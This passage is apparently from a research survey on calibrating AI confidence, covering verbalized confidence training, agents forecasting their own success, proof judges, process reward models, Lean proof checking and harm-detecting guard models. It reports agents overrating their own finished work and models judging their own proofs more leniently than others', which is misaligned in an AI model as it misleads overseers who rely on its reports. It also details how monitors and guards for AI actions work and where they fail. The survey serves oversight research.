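The problem with the 30B model's first number resembles one that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled answers from three open models before any confidence training. Nearly all the stated confidences took one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5.

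Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for the numbers it states. The push towards a number is the probability of stating it multiplied by how much better it scores than the model's average. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3, and the model states 0.9 on 98% of attempts and 0.3 on the other 2%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3, so the average penalty is about 0.563. The push towards 0.3 is 0.02 × (0.563 − 0.21), or about 0.007. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.5 × (0.39 − 0.21) = 0.09, about 13 times as strong.

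When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model with RLCR, its expected calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't improve, because the training mostly shifted probability among a few confidence values the model often used. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and labels each response with the average of the question's success rate and that response's own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the example with eight attempts, each right answer gets 0.875 and each wrong one 0.375, so the labels still average 0.75, the question's success rate. The method then picks equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, so that training covers the whole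 range. It trains the model on the confidence number in every example, but on the working only when the answer is right.

Starting from this stage improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, both on eight sets of mathematics problems and on eight other sets. RLCR's average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on the mathematics sets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the others. CALIBER was not one of the five, so whether the same stage would free its first number is an open question.

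### Agents predicting their own success

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task, such as by editing files and running programs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks. The average task involves changing 107 lines of code across four files. The confidence estimates were about whether the finished patch solved the task.

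Each model wrote patches, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the patch was written, this second agent could read the task and the code. Afterwards it could also read the patch, but it couldn't run any tests. In another version, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving the estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
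|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of 70% and 73% nearly satisfy the consistency rule, but both are about twice the true rate. Gemini's estimates break the rule by 22 points. Its estimate before the work was 99%, which left no room to mark some tasks as harder than others.

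All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before seeing the patch than after. This is odd because a reviewer can always ignore the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent more confident and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. The overconfidence is far too large to be chance, but with 100 tasks, and only 22 successes for Gemini, the difference in sorting could easily be. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before seeing the patch and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.70.

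The bug-finding prompt lowered expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. On one task, a patch that turned out to fail added a book identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch 85% confidence. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

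For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the prompt seems to have lowered the reviewer's estimates without helping it tell good patches from bad. Fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates would have improved calibration more, with an ECE of 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on bad patches suggest that these reviewers were detecting faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

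### Results on later models

These three models are now several generations old. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a small study of later models on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. After finishing, each agent rated its own work from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the rating with the official score on hidden tests.

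Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their ratings had little relation to their scores on individual tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving ratings in the mid-90s to programs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. Its average score was 96.8, which left little room to overrate itself, so the underrating may be another case of the hard-easy effect. On the one task where it did very badly, rebuilding PHP, it rated its attempt at about 70 but scored 7. Sol also rated its PHP attempt at about 70 and scored 14.5.

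These ratings aren't probabilities of success. A program that passes 95% of its tests may be useless to someone who needs all of it to work, so a rating of 95 could be accurate even if the chance that the whole job is done is near zero. The prompt also asked only how well the agent had done, without saying that hidden tests would determine the score, so some of the gap may come from agents interpreting the scale differently. The study didn't collect self-ratings from the paper's newest agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

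### Doubts in the middle of a task

The consistency rule applies throughout a task. If an agent succeeds on 27% of its tasks, its confidence should average 27% at the start, halfway through and at the end. Claude Opus 4.5's average was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at the three-quarter mark, and then the reviewer of the finished patches gave 61%.

Kaddour and colleagues call this fall "cold feet". Average confidence on successes and failures stayed within five points of each other throughout, so the fall would give an overseer little help in deciding which tasks to stop early. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38). GPT-5.2-Codex had a lower ECE at the three-quarter mark (0.19) than before or after the work, but only because its average confidence had fallen towards the true success rate, and its AUROC at that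 point was only 0.53.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in five open models that searched the web to answer difficult questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, although only 31% of the attempts eventually succeeded. Its AUROC at that point was 0.60. At the end, confidence averaged 65%, still far too high, but its AUROC had risen to 0.85.

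The proposed explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, on average 8.5 times per attempt on the BrowseComp questions. Confidence stated halfway through seems to describe the current line of search instead of the whole task. Confidence stated just before the last change of direction had almost no correlation with success, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after the change. On programming tasks, where changes to files persist and agents change direction less often, confidence at the halfway point predicted success better, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three of the models.

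Interrupting a search because the agent's confidence is low partway through is a poor policy. If an overseer had flagged every attempt with confidence below 90% at the halfway point, 64% of the flagged attempts would have failed, compared with 62% of all attempts. Letting the agent finish, and restarting it if its final confidence was low, gave higher accuracy for the same number of steps.

Shorter tasks may be different. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning on a factual question seemed unreliable. A small classifier then decided whether to look up more information. This caught 88% of the wrong answers, up from 15% before training, though a high rate is easier to reach when, as here, the model gets most of the questions wrong. The marker has no probability attached, so it can't be calibrated,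 but it comes early enough for the overseer to act on it.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Training may help an agent forecast whether it will succeed at the whole task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen agent to state its confidence at each step and rewarded it according to whether the whole attempt succeeded. On recorded attempts at household tasks, text games and online shopping, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

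Part of this is less impressive than it looks, because a formula using only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 and beat the trained agent on the household tasks and the games. The agent's confidence still carried some information after Hathidara adjusted for step number and length.

An agent can also get a high AUROC by knowing which tasks are hard. Suppose it attempts two tasks ten times each, succeeds nine times on one and once on the other, and always states 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because the agent gives successful and failed attempts the same number. Its stated confidence therefore describes the question, even if it was prompted for its confidence in the attempt.

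Hathidara therefore compared attempts at the same task, using agents trained by acting in the household environment rather than on recordings. Training lowered their ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the agents could recognize which tasks they were likely to fail, but had much more trouble telling a successful attempt at a task from a failed one. An overseer could use confidence scores like these to decide which tasks to hand over, but not which attempt to stop.

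## Does confidence in the answer say anything about the steps?

An agent's confidence halfway through a task should describe the whole task. Someone reading half a proof may also want to know whether the half already written is sound. Researchers often use a single "step score" for three different events:

- the latest step is valid, meaning that it follows from what comes before it
- every step so far is valid
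- the partial solution will lead to a right answer

Suppose a model is asked whether 17 × 23 + 10 is odd or even. It writes "17 × 23 = 371" and then "371 + 10 = 381". The multiplication is wrong, since 17 × 23 is 391, but the addition follows correctly from it. The model will almost certainly answer "odd", which is right because the true total, 401, is also odd. After the addition, the probability should be 1 that the latest step is valid, 0 that every step so far is valid, and nearly 1 that the answer will be right.

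A model can also have a good chance of reaching the right answer after a wrong step, because it may correct the mistake later. "Let n be the smallest such number" may be a sound way to open an Olympiad problem, but if the model solves only 5% of these problems, its confidence in reaching the right answer should still be about 5%.

The three probabilities also change differently, on average, as a solution gets longer. Calibrated confidence in success stays level, by the consistency rule. The share of solutions with no error so far can only fall, even if confidence in each new step stays high, as in the earlier thirty-step example.

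In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured how much an error reduces the chance of success. They took 800 failed solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to mathematics problems it usually gets wrong. A judge model flagged the first wrong step in each solution, and the small model then tried again from just before that step and from just after it. It reached the right answer in 13.3% of attempts from before the flagged step and 6.9% of attempts from after it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. If the flags are right, the probability that every step so far is valid falls from 1 to 0 at the flagged step, but the probability of success falls only from 0.13 to 0.07.

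### How often right answers have invalid proofs

The largest human check of this question is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which collected 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs were marked by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time.

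For 112 of the problems, which had definite final answers, the judges checked the proofs only in solutions that reached the right answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

In the paper, 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This seems to be a share of all its answers, not just the right ones, because otherwise requiring a correct proof would have cut o3's accuracy by about 40%. If so, roughly 70% of o3's right answers had correct proofs, compared with a little over 90% of Gemini's.

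If both models had been perfectly calibrated about their answers, o3's confidence would have overstated the chance of a valid proof by 25 to 30 percentage points, and Gemini's by 7 or 8. An overseer therefore can't apply a correction measured on one model to another, even if both do equally well on final answers. A single correction may not work even for one model, because invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and in geometry.

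The text of the proofs gave little warning that they were wrong. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of these. o3 also lost the most accuracy when a valid proof was required.

These models are old, and newer ones write far better proofs. The results still show that final-answer accuracy can't be used to determine how often a model reaches a right answer through invalid steps, though they don't show how often current models do this.

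### Asking a model to judge the proof

If confidence in an answer is a poor guide to whether its proof is valid, an overseer could have a model read the proof instead. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on 292 proofs, 36% of them valid. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another. GPT-4.1 agreed 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have reached by calling every proof invalid.

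Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than they judged other models' proofs. o3 judged its own proofs correctly 76.9% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them correctly 91.6% of the time. Gemini judged its own proofs correctly 79.4% of the time, while o3 judged them correctly 85.9% of the time. Difficulty alone can't explain these gaps, because both models judged the same proofs. An overseer may therefore get a more accurate check from a different model than from the one that wrote the proof.

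Results from 2026 are less encouraging about judges in general. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBench*, had five models write proofs for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven models graded them too. Three of the judges compare as follows:

| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed | Chance that a passed proof is valid |
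|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 73% |

The chance that a passed proof is valid follows from the other figures. The experts failed 32.3% of the proofs, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of those, or 12.3% of all proofs. About a sixth of the proofs it passed were therefore flawed. A pass from Llama 4 Maverick raises the chance that a proof is valid only from 68% to 73%.

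DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed two fifths of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones. The judges' leniency also varied by field. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, while DeepSeek-V3 scored complex analysis proofs 0.14 lower. Stricter grading instructions barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts.

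The chance that a passed proof is valid also depends on what share of the graded proofs are valid. If a judge with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates graded a set in which 10% of the proofs were valid, only 21% of the proofs it passed would be valid.

In practice, the error rates change with the problems too. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tests whether models can prove lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a theorem) from new research papers. In September 2025, GPT-5 judged its own proofs and accepted 12.3%. Experts who reviewed a sample confirmed 83% of its acceptances, which suggests that it passed only about 2% of the flawed proofs. For the other two models, the experts confirmed 67% and 80%. These figures are rough because the experts reviewed only 44 proofs in all.

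Later judges disagreed widely. In the April 2026 round, GPT-5.5 accepted 30.8% of Gemini 3.1's proofs, while Gemini 3.1 accepted 69.2% of its own proofs, so on at least 38% of them one of the two judges was wrong. Nobody has yet published expert verdicts on that round, so the benchmark reports the stricter judge's figure.

Judging each step separately makes a judge even stricter. In February 2026, GPT-5 accepted 29.6% of its own proofs when it judged each as a whole, but only 15% when it judged each step and rejected any proof with a failed step. Peyronnet and colleagues consider this too strict, because the judge often rejects steps for imprecisions that wouldn't matter to a person. Under this rule, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps would reject about 40% of valid ten-step proofs if its mistakes were independent.

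### What a process reward model's score means

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Developers use these scores to choose the best of several attempts or to drop unpromising attempts early.

To train a process reward model, developers need a label for each step. They can have people or a judge model mark the step as right or wrong, or they can have a language model continue from the step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. These labels measure different things. A person would give "17 × 23 = 371" a label of 0, while continuations would give it a label close to 1 because nearly all of them still reach the right answer. Some process reward models learn from a mixture of both, so it isn't obvious which probability, if any, their scores estimate.

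Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, interpret the score as a probability of success:

p = Pr(the model eventually gives a right answer | question q, steps x₁ to x_t)

The probability of success from a half-finished solution depends on which model continues it. From the same steps, a strong model might succeed nine times in ten and a weak one two times in ten. A process reward model takes only the question and the steps as input, so it has to give both cases the same score, which can't be right for both.

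The researchers tested a leading process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by having six language models continue from partial solutions and comparing its scores with their success rates. They used MATH-500 and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder contest. They then retrained the model's output layer on success rates from 500 other questions, separately for each language model. These are the results for three of the six:

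| ECE for success | MATH-500: before | MATH-500: after | AIME: before | AIME: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Before retraining, most of the error was overestimation. The 0.004 is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so giving scores near zero is enough to achieve it.

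Part of the original error may come from the choice of target. A model can write many valid steps on a hard problem and still fail, so a score that tracks validity will be far too high if read as a probability of success. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the same process reward model against human labels of whether steps were valid. Its AUROC was 0.954, and after a simple correction fitted on 100 labelled solutions, its ECE was 0.012. They used different problems, so the comparison is loose, but the scores seem much better evidence of validity than of success.

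Calibration doesn't matter when a developer only wants to pick the highest-scoring attempt, since this depends only on the order of the scores. It matters when the score determines how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then to have a probability C of at least one success, the developer needs about

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For C = 0.99, this is 7 attempts when p = 0.5 and 44 when p = 0.1. A developer who trusts a score of 0.5 when the truth is 0.1 will make 7 attempts and have only a 52% chance of a success.

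Park and colleagues saw this with Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH-500. With a limit of 64 attempts, the method made only about one attempt per question when it used the uncorrected scores, so accuracy was 79.9%, no better than with a single attempt. With the retrained scores, it used 23% of the limit and reached 83.7%, compared with 85.4% for all 64 attempts. To be cautious, the method sets the number of attempts using a low estimate from the retrained model, which the true probability should exceed about 90% of the time.

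### Does confidence get worse along the chain?

Many studies don't label individual steps as correct or incorrect, which limits what they can show. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solve 300 grade-school mathematics problems, averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each step, and converted each average into a confidence between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

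Zhao had only final answers to use as labels, so, as he acknowledges, his curves describe how well confidence predicts eventual success, not whether each step is correct. A model could assign perfectly accurate probabilities to its individual steps and still produce the same curve, so the curves don't show that the model becomes less aware of its errors as it goes on.

The rise in ECE is weak evidence even as a result about success. At the first step, the conversion gave all 300 problems a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, while the model's accuracy was 63%. The ECE of 0.186 is essentially the gap between that confidence and the accuracy. Average confidence hardly changed at later steps, so the ECE of 0.312 at the eighth step implies that only about half of the solutions that reached it were right. Longer solutions probably belong to harder problems, so the change in which problems are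 included at each step could explain the rise by itself. Zhao also reports a rank correlation of only 0.27 between a step's position and its ECE (p = 0.45), whereas a steady rise would give a correlation of 1.

A different measurement from the same study predicted success better. After each step, Zhao had the model finish the solution five times and used entropy to measure how much its answers varied. When entropy never rose from one step to the next, 68.8% of the final answers were right, compared with 46.8% for the other solutions. On 500 harder problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. The total fall in entropy didn't predict success, since a model can also settle quickly on a wrong answer. Here the target and the labels match, because sampling completions directly measures where a partial solution is heading.

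### Confidence in each step

Liu and colleagues compare solutions to the same problem to help find the faulty step in a failed one. Their method samples 20 solutions, keeps those with the correct final answer, and gives a step high confidence if it resembles steps that those solutions share. A more elaborate version represents each solution as a graph of intermediate results and learns which parts of the graph recur.

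The graph version had the best AUROC in seven of nine model-dataset combinations, though the values ranged only from 0.58 to 0.81. Its ECE was between 0.18 and 0.41, so its scores shouldn't be read as probabilities. This isn't surprising, because the method measures how typical a step is of successful solutions. A valid but unusual step gets a low score, and an invalid shortcut gets a high one if enough solutions use it and still reach the right answer.

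The step scores can still help a model correct a wrong answer. Showing them to the model raised its rate of successful corrections by up to 13.5% over just telling it that the answer was wrong. The method can also use the model's most common answer in place of an answer key. On questions that combine several facts, this lowered AUROC from 0.81 to 0.78 for a DeepSeek model and from 0.65 to 0.57 for a Llama model, whose most common answers were often wrong.

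The judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested in November 2026 comes closer to a calibrated probability that a step is valid. Their company, FuturixAI, built it from a Qwen model with about 27 billion parameters. It reads a solution up to step k, answers the question "is step k correct?", and gives a probability for each option without writing any text. It answers with the options in both orders and averages the results, since judges often favour an option because of its position. A correction with two fitted numbers, a and b, then adjusts the probability:

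corrected log-odds = a × (original log-odds) + b

The researchers tested it on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions with 16,548 labelled steps, in which people have marked the first error. Its ECE was 0.073 without any labels and 0.011 after fitting the correction on 100 labelled solutions. An ordinary judge built on the same underlying model went from 0.211 to 0.015, so the labels almost removed the difference in ECE. The judges still differed in how well they separated valid steps from invalid ones, with AUROCs of 0.972 and 0.940.

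These results suggest that confidence about steps is fairly easy to calibrate given labelled steps that resemble the overseer's. The correction may not carry over to other material. The same judge learned its correction for final answers on problems of mixed difficulty. When it assessed final answers to problems that the small model mostly failed, it gave them an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. On programming tasks, only 74% of the answers it rated above 0.9 before correction were right, perhaps because a judge that reads code without running it misses some failures.

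Asking "is step k correct?" helps locate an error. But the probabilities that individual steps are correct don't determine the probability that the whole proof is, so an overseer deciding whether to accept a proof should ask about it as a whole and calibrate that answer separately.

### Replacing confidence with a proof checker

For some mathematics, an overseer no longer needs a probability for each step. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program called a kernel can check every inference against fixed rules.

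On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. Two independently written kernels also accepted the full proof, which guards against a bug in any one checker. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the conclusion as an extra axiom.

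Stated confidence in each module could not have shown that the whole proof was valid. Even if a system had given each of the 175,187 modules a perfectly calibrated 0.9999 chance of being valid, the chance that all of them were valid would be about one in 40 million, assuming independent errors. To reach 90% for the whole proof, each module would need a probability of about 0.9999994, and testing whether such a number is calibrated would take millions of labelled modules.

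The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which has none at points whose real part is greater than 1. A formal statement that mistakenly covered only those points would be true and easy to prove, and every kernel would accept the proof, but it wouldn't settle the hypothesis.

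*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) therefore treats the statement separately. The formal statement belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. After the release, volunteers put the statement in its own file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

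Not every part of the release had this protection. It also proves results about a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release supplied its own statements of those results. In two of the statements, a strict inequality excludes real zeros that the hypothesis isn't meant to cover. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would make both statements false. A person has to check that those lines are right, but there are only about twenty.

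This kind of checking has quickly become practical. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best specialized Lean model they compared solved under 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 83% in ordinary language. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had formulated its results fully in Lean.

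Most questions don't come with a vetted formal statement, so a system may have to write one itself. Suppose it translates 100 questions into Lean and proves every statement, but only 90 of the translations are faithful to the original questions. The right confidence that a given question has been settled is then 0.9, even though every proof is valid. The overseer therefore needs a calibrated probability that the translation is faithful, however many steps the proof contains.

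## Can a system be calibrated about the harm it might do?

Lean can check a proof against fixed rules, but no such rules determine whether an action will hurt someone. An overseer who wants to prevent harm still needs probabilities, and "the probability of harm" can mean several things.

Four different numbers about the risk of an action can all be right at once. Suppose an agent is about to email a company's customer list to an outside address, and 90% of the people who might review the email would call it unsafe. In four out of five cases like this, the recipient is a contractor who is entitled to the list. The email hurts someone only in the fifth, so the chance of harm is 20%. If such a leak does $50,000 of damage on average, the expected harm is $10,000. An overseer who doesn't know exactly how often the recipient is a contractor might only be able to say that the chance of harm is at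 most 40%.

| Target | In the example | When someone can label it |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer would call the action unsafe | 90% | Whenever someone pays a reviewer |
| The action hurts someone | 20% | Only if the agent takes the action and someone traces the harm back to it |
| Expected harm, weighted by severity | $10,000 | As for actual harm, but someone also has to measure the damage |
| An upper limit on the chance of harm | 40% | Never for a single action, though the outcomes of many actions can show that a limit was too low |

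Reviewers' verdicts are by far the easiest of these labels to collect, and they can unintentionally replace actual harm as the target. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard for agents that operate a phone. Their formula refers to whether an action leads to an unsafe outcome, but the annotators saw only the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, and were not allowed to see what happened next. It makes sense to hide the outcome from the safeguard, which has to decide before the agent acts, but hiding it from the annotators as well changes the target from harm to a judgement about harm.

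An upper limit on the probability of harm only has to be at least as high as the true probability, so it isn't meant to be calibrated. If 100 actions each have a limit of 40% and 20 of them hurt someone, the limit has held. A limit of 100% always holds but could lead an overseer to block every action, so the overseer also has to check how many harmless actions a limit would block.

### Blocked actions leave no evidence

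Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. A guard gives 900 of them a 1% chance of harm and allows them, and nine hurt someone. It gives the other 100 an 80% chance of harm and blocks them. The guard is perfectly calibrated on the actions it allowed. If it had allowed the other 100, 80 of them might have hurt someone, or only five. Nobody can tell which from the outcomes, because the blocked actions were never carried out.

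A guard that learns from outcomes can correct its estimates of harm only for the kinds of action it allows. If it wrongly gives deleting temporary files an 80% chance of harm, it will keep blocking these deletions and never get evidence that they are harmless.

An overseer could let a random sample of blocked actions through to see whether they cause harm. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for an agent that controls a power station. Running the blocked actions in a simulation is safer, but it reveals only the kinds of harm the simulation includes. Reviewers can also judge the blocked actions, but this again measures their opinion of the harm rather than the harm itself.

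### How well calibrated are guard models?

A guard model judges whether a prompt or response is harmful, and researchers test its judgments against reviewers' verdicts. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports widespread overconfidence in nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses.

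Newer measurements are somewhat better. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose models on items from existing safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Each model decided whether to flag an item, and Hu took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two verdicts. ECE averaged 0.13 for the guards, excluding benchmarks that overlapped with their training data, and 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so it wasn't built to catch some of the items it missed.

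A guard can miss half the harmful items and still be perfectly calibrated. If half the items in a set are harmful, a guard that misses half of those and never raises a false alarm is right 75% of the time. If it states 75% confidence in every verdict, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

Hu also measured calibration separately for harmful and harmless items. These are the results for three of the general-purpose models:

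| | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items missed | 54.1% | 26.1% | 7.7% |
| Harmless items flagged | 9.8% | 15.1% | 84.8% |
| ECE, all items | 0.127 | 0.195 | 0.368 |
| ECE, harmful items | 0.310 | 0.250 | 0.030 |
| ECE, harmless items | 0.063 | 0.139 | 0.730 |

Of the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo had the lowest overall ECE and also missed the most harmful items. Llama looks almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items because it flags nearly everything as harmful with high confidence.

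Recalibration doesn't fix this. Temperature scaling, a standard method, divides the log-odds of every verdict by one fitted number. For Llama the number was 9.0, which lowers a confidence of 99% to 62%. The method cut expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 across the general-purpose models but changed no verdicts, so OLMo still missed 54% of the harmful items.

Sending uncertain items to a person helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. When a reviewer took the half of the items each model was least confident about, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo's error rate fell from 32.2% to 24.7%.

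These are small open models, and models of that size can be better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduced ResponseGuard, which reads a request, a response and any image, and gives a probability of harm without writing any text. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. A rival guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one.

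Scores that are nearly all 0 or 1 are hard to use. An overseer who wants to block at most 1% of harmless responses would normally raise the threshold until false alarms became that rare, but these scores leave almost no range in which to move it. Under that 1% limit, the reasoning guard's recall (the share of harmful responses it catches) fell to about a tenth of what it was without the limit.

Because ResponseGuard is fast, it can check an answer after every sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checking may explain some of those interruptions, since each new sentence is another chance for a false alarm.

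### When harm is rare

Half of Hu's test items are harmful, but harmful messages usually make up a smaller share of real traffic. About 82% of the test items that OLMo flagged were harmful. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful and that OLMo has the same error rates. Among a million messages, it would flag 459 harmful ones and about 98,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 0.5% of its flags would be right.

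If the messages otherwise resemble the test items, an overseer can correct for the different rate of harm. The odds of harm were 1 to 1 in the test and are 1 to 999 in use, so the overseer can take a probability that was calibrated on the test and divide its odds by 999. A probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes about 0.009. To make this correction, the overseer has to know the real rate of harm.

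The usual scores are also less useful when harm is rare. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and compare four guards. One gives every action a probability of harm of 0, and another gives every action the average rate, 0.001. The other two single out the same 100 actions, eight of which are harmful, and give every other action 0.0002. The "calibrated detector" gives the 100 actions the correct probability, 0.08, while the "alarmist detector" gives them 0.5.

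| Guard | ECE | Brier | AUROC | ECE, harmful actions only | Harmful actions found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1 on average |
| Always 0.001 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1 on average |
| Calibrated detector | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Alarmist detector | 0.0042 | 0.0027 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 8 |

The guard that always states 0 misses every harmful action but has an ECE of only 0.001, while the alarmist detector finds eight of the ten harmful actions and has an ECE four times worse. The Brier score barely separates the calibrated detector from the two useless guards. AUROC does separate them, but it does not penalize the alarmist detector's exaggeration. The ten bins usually used for ECE also group together every probability below 0.1, so a guard could swap its estimates of one in 20 and one in 20,000 without changing its ECE.

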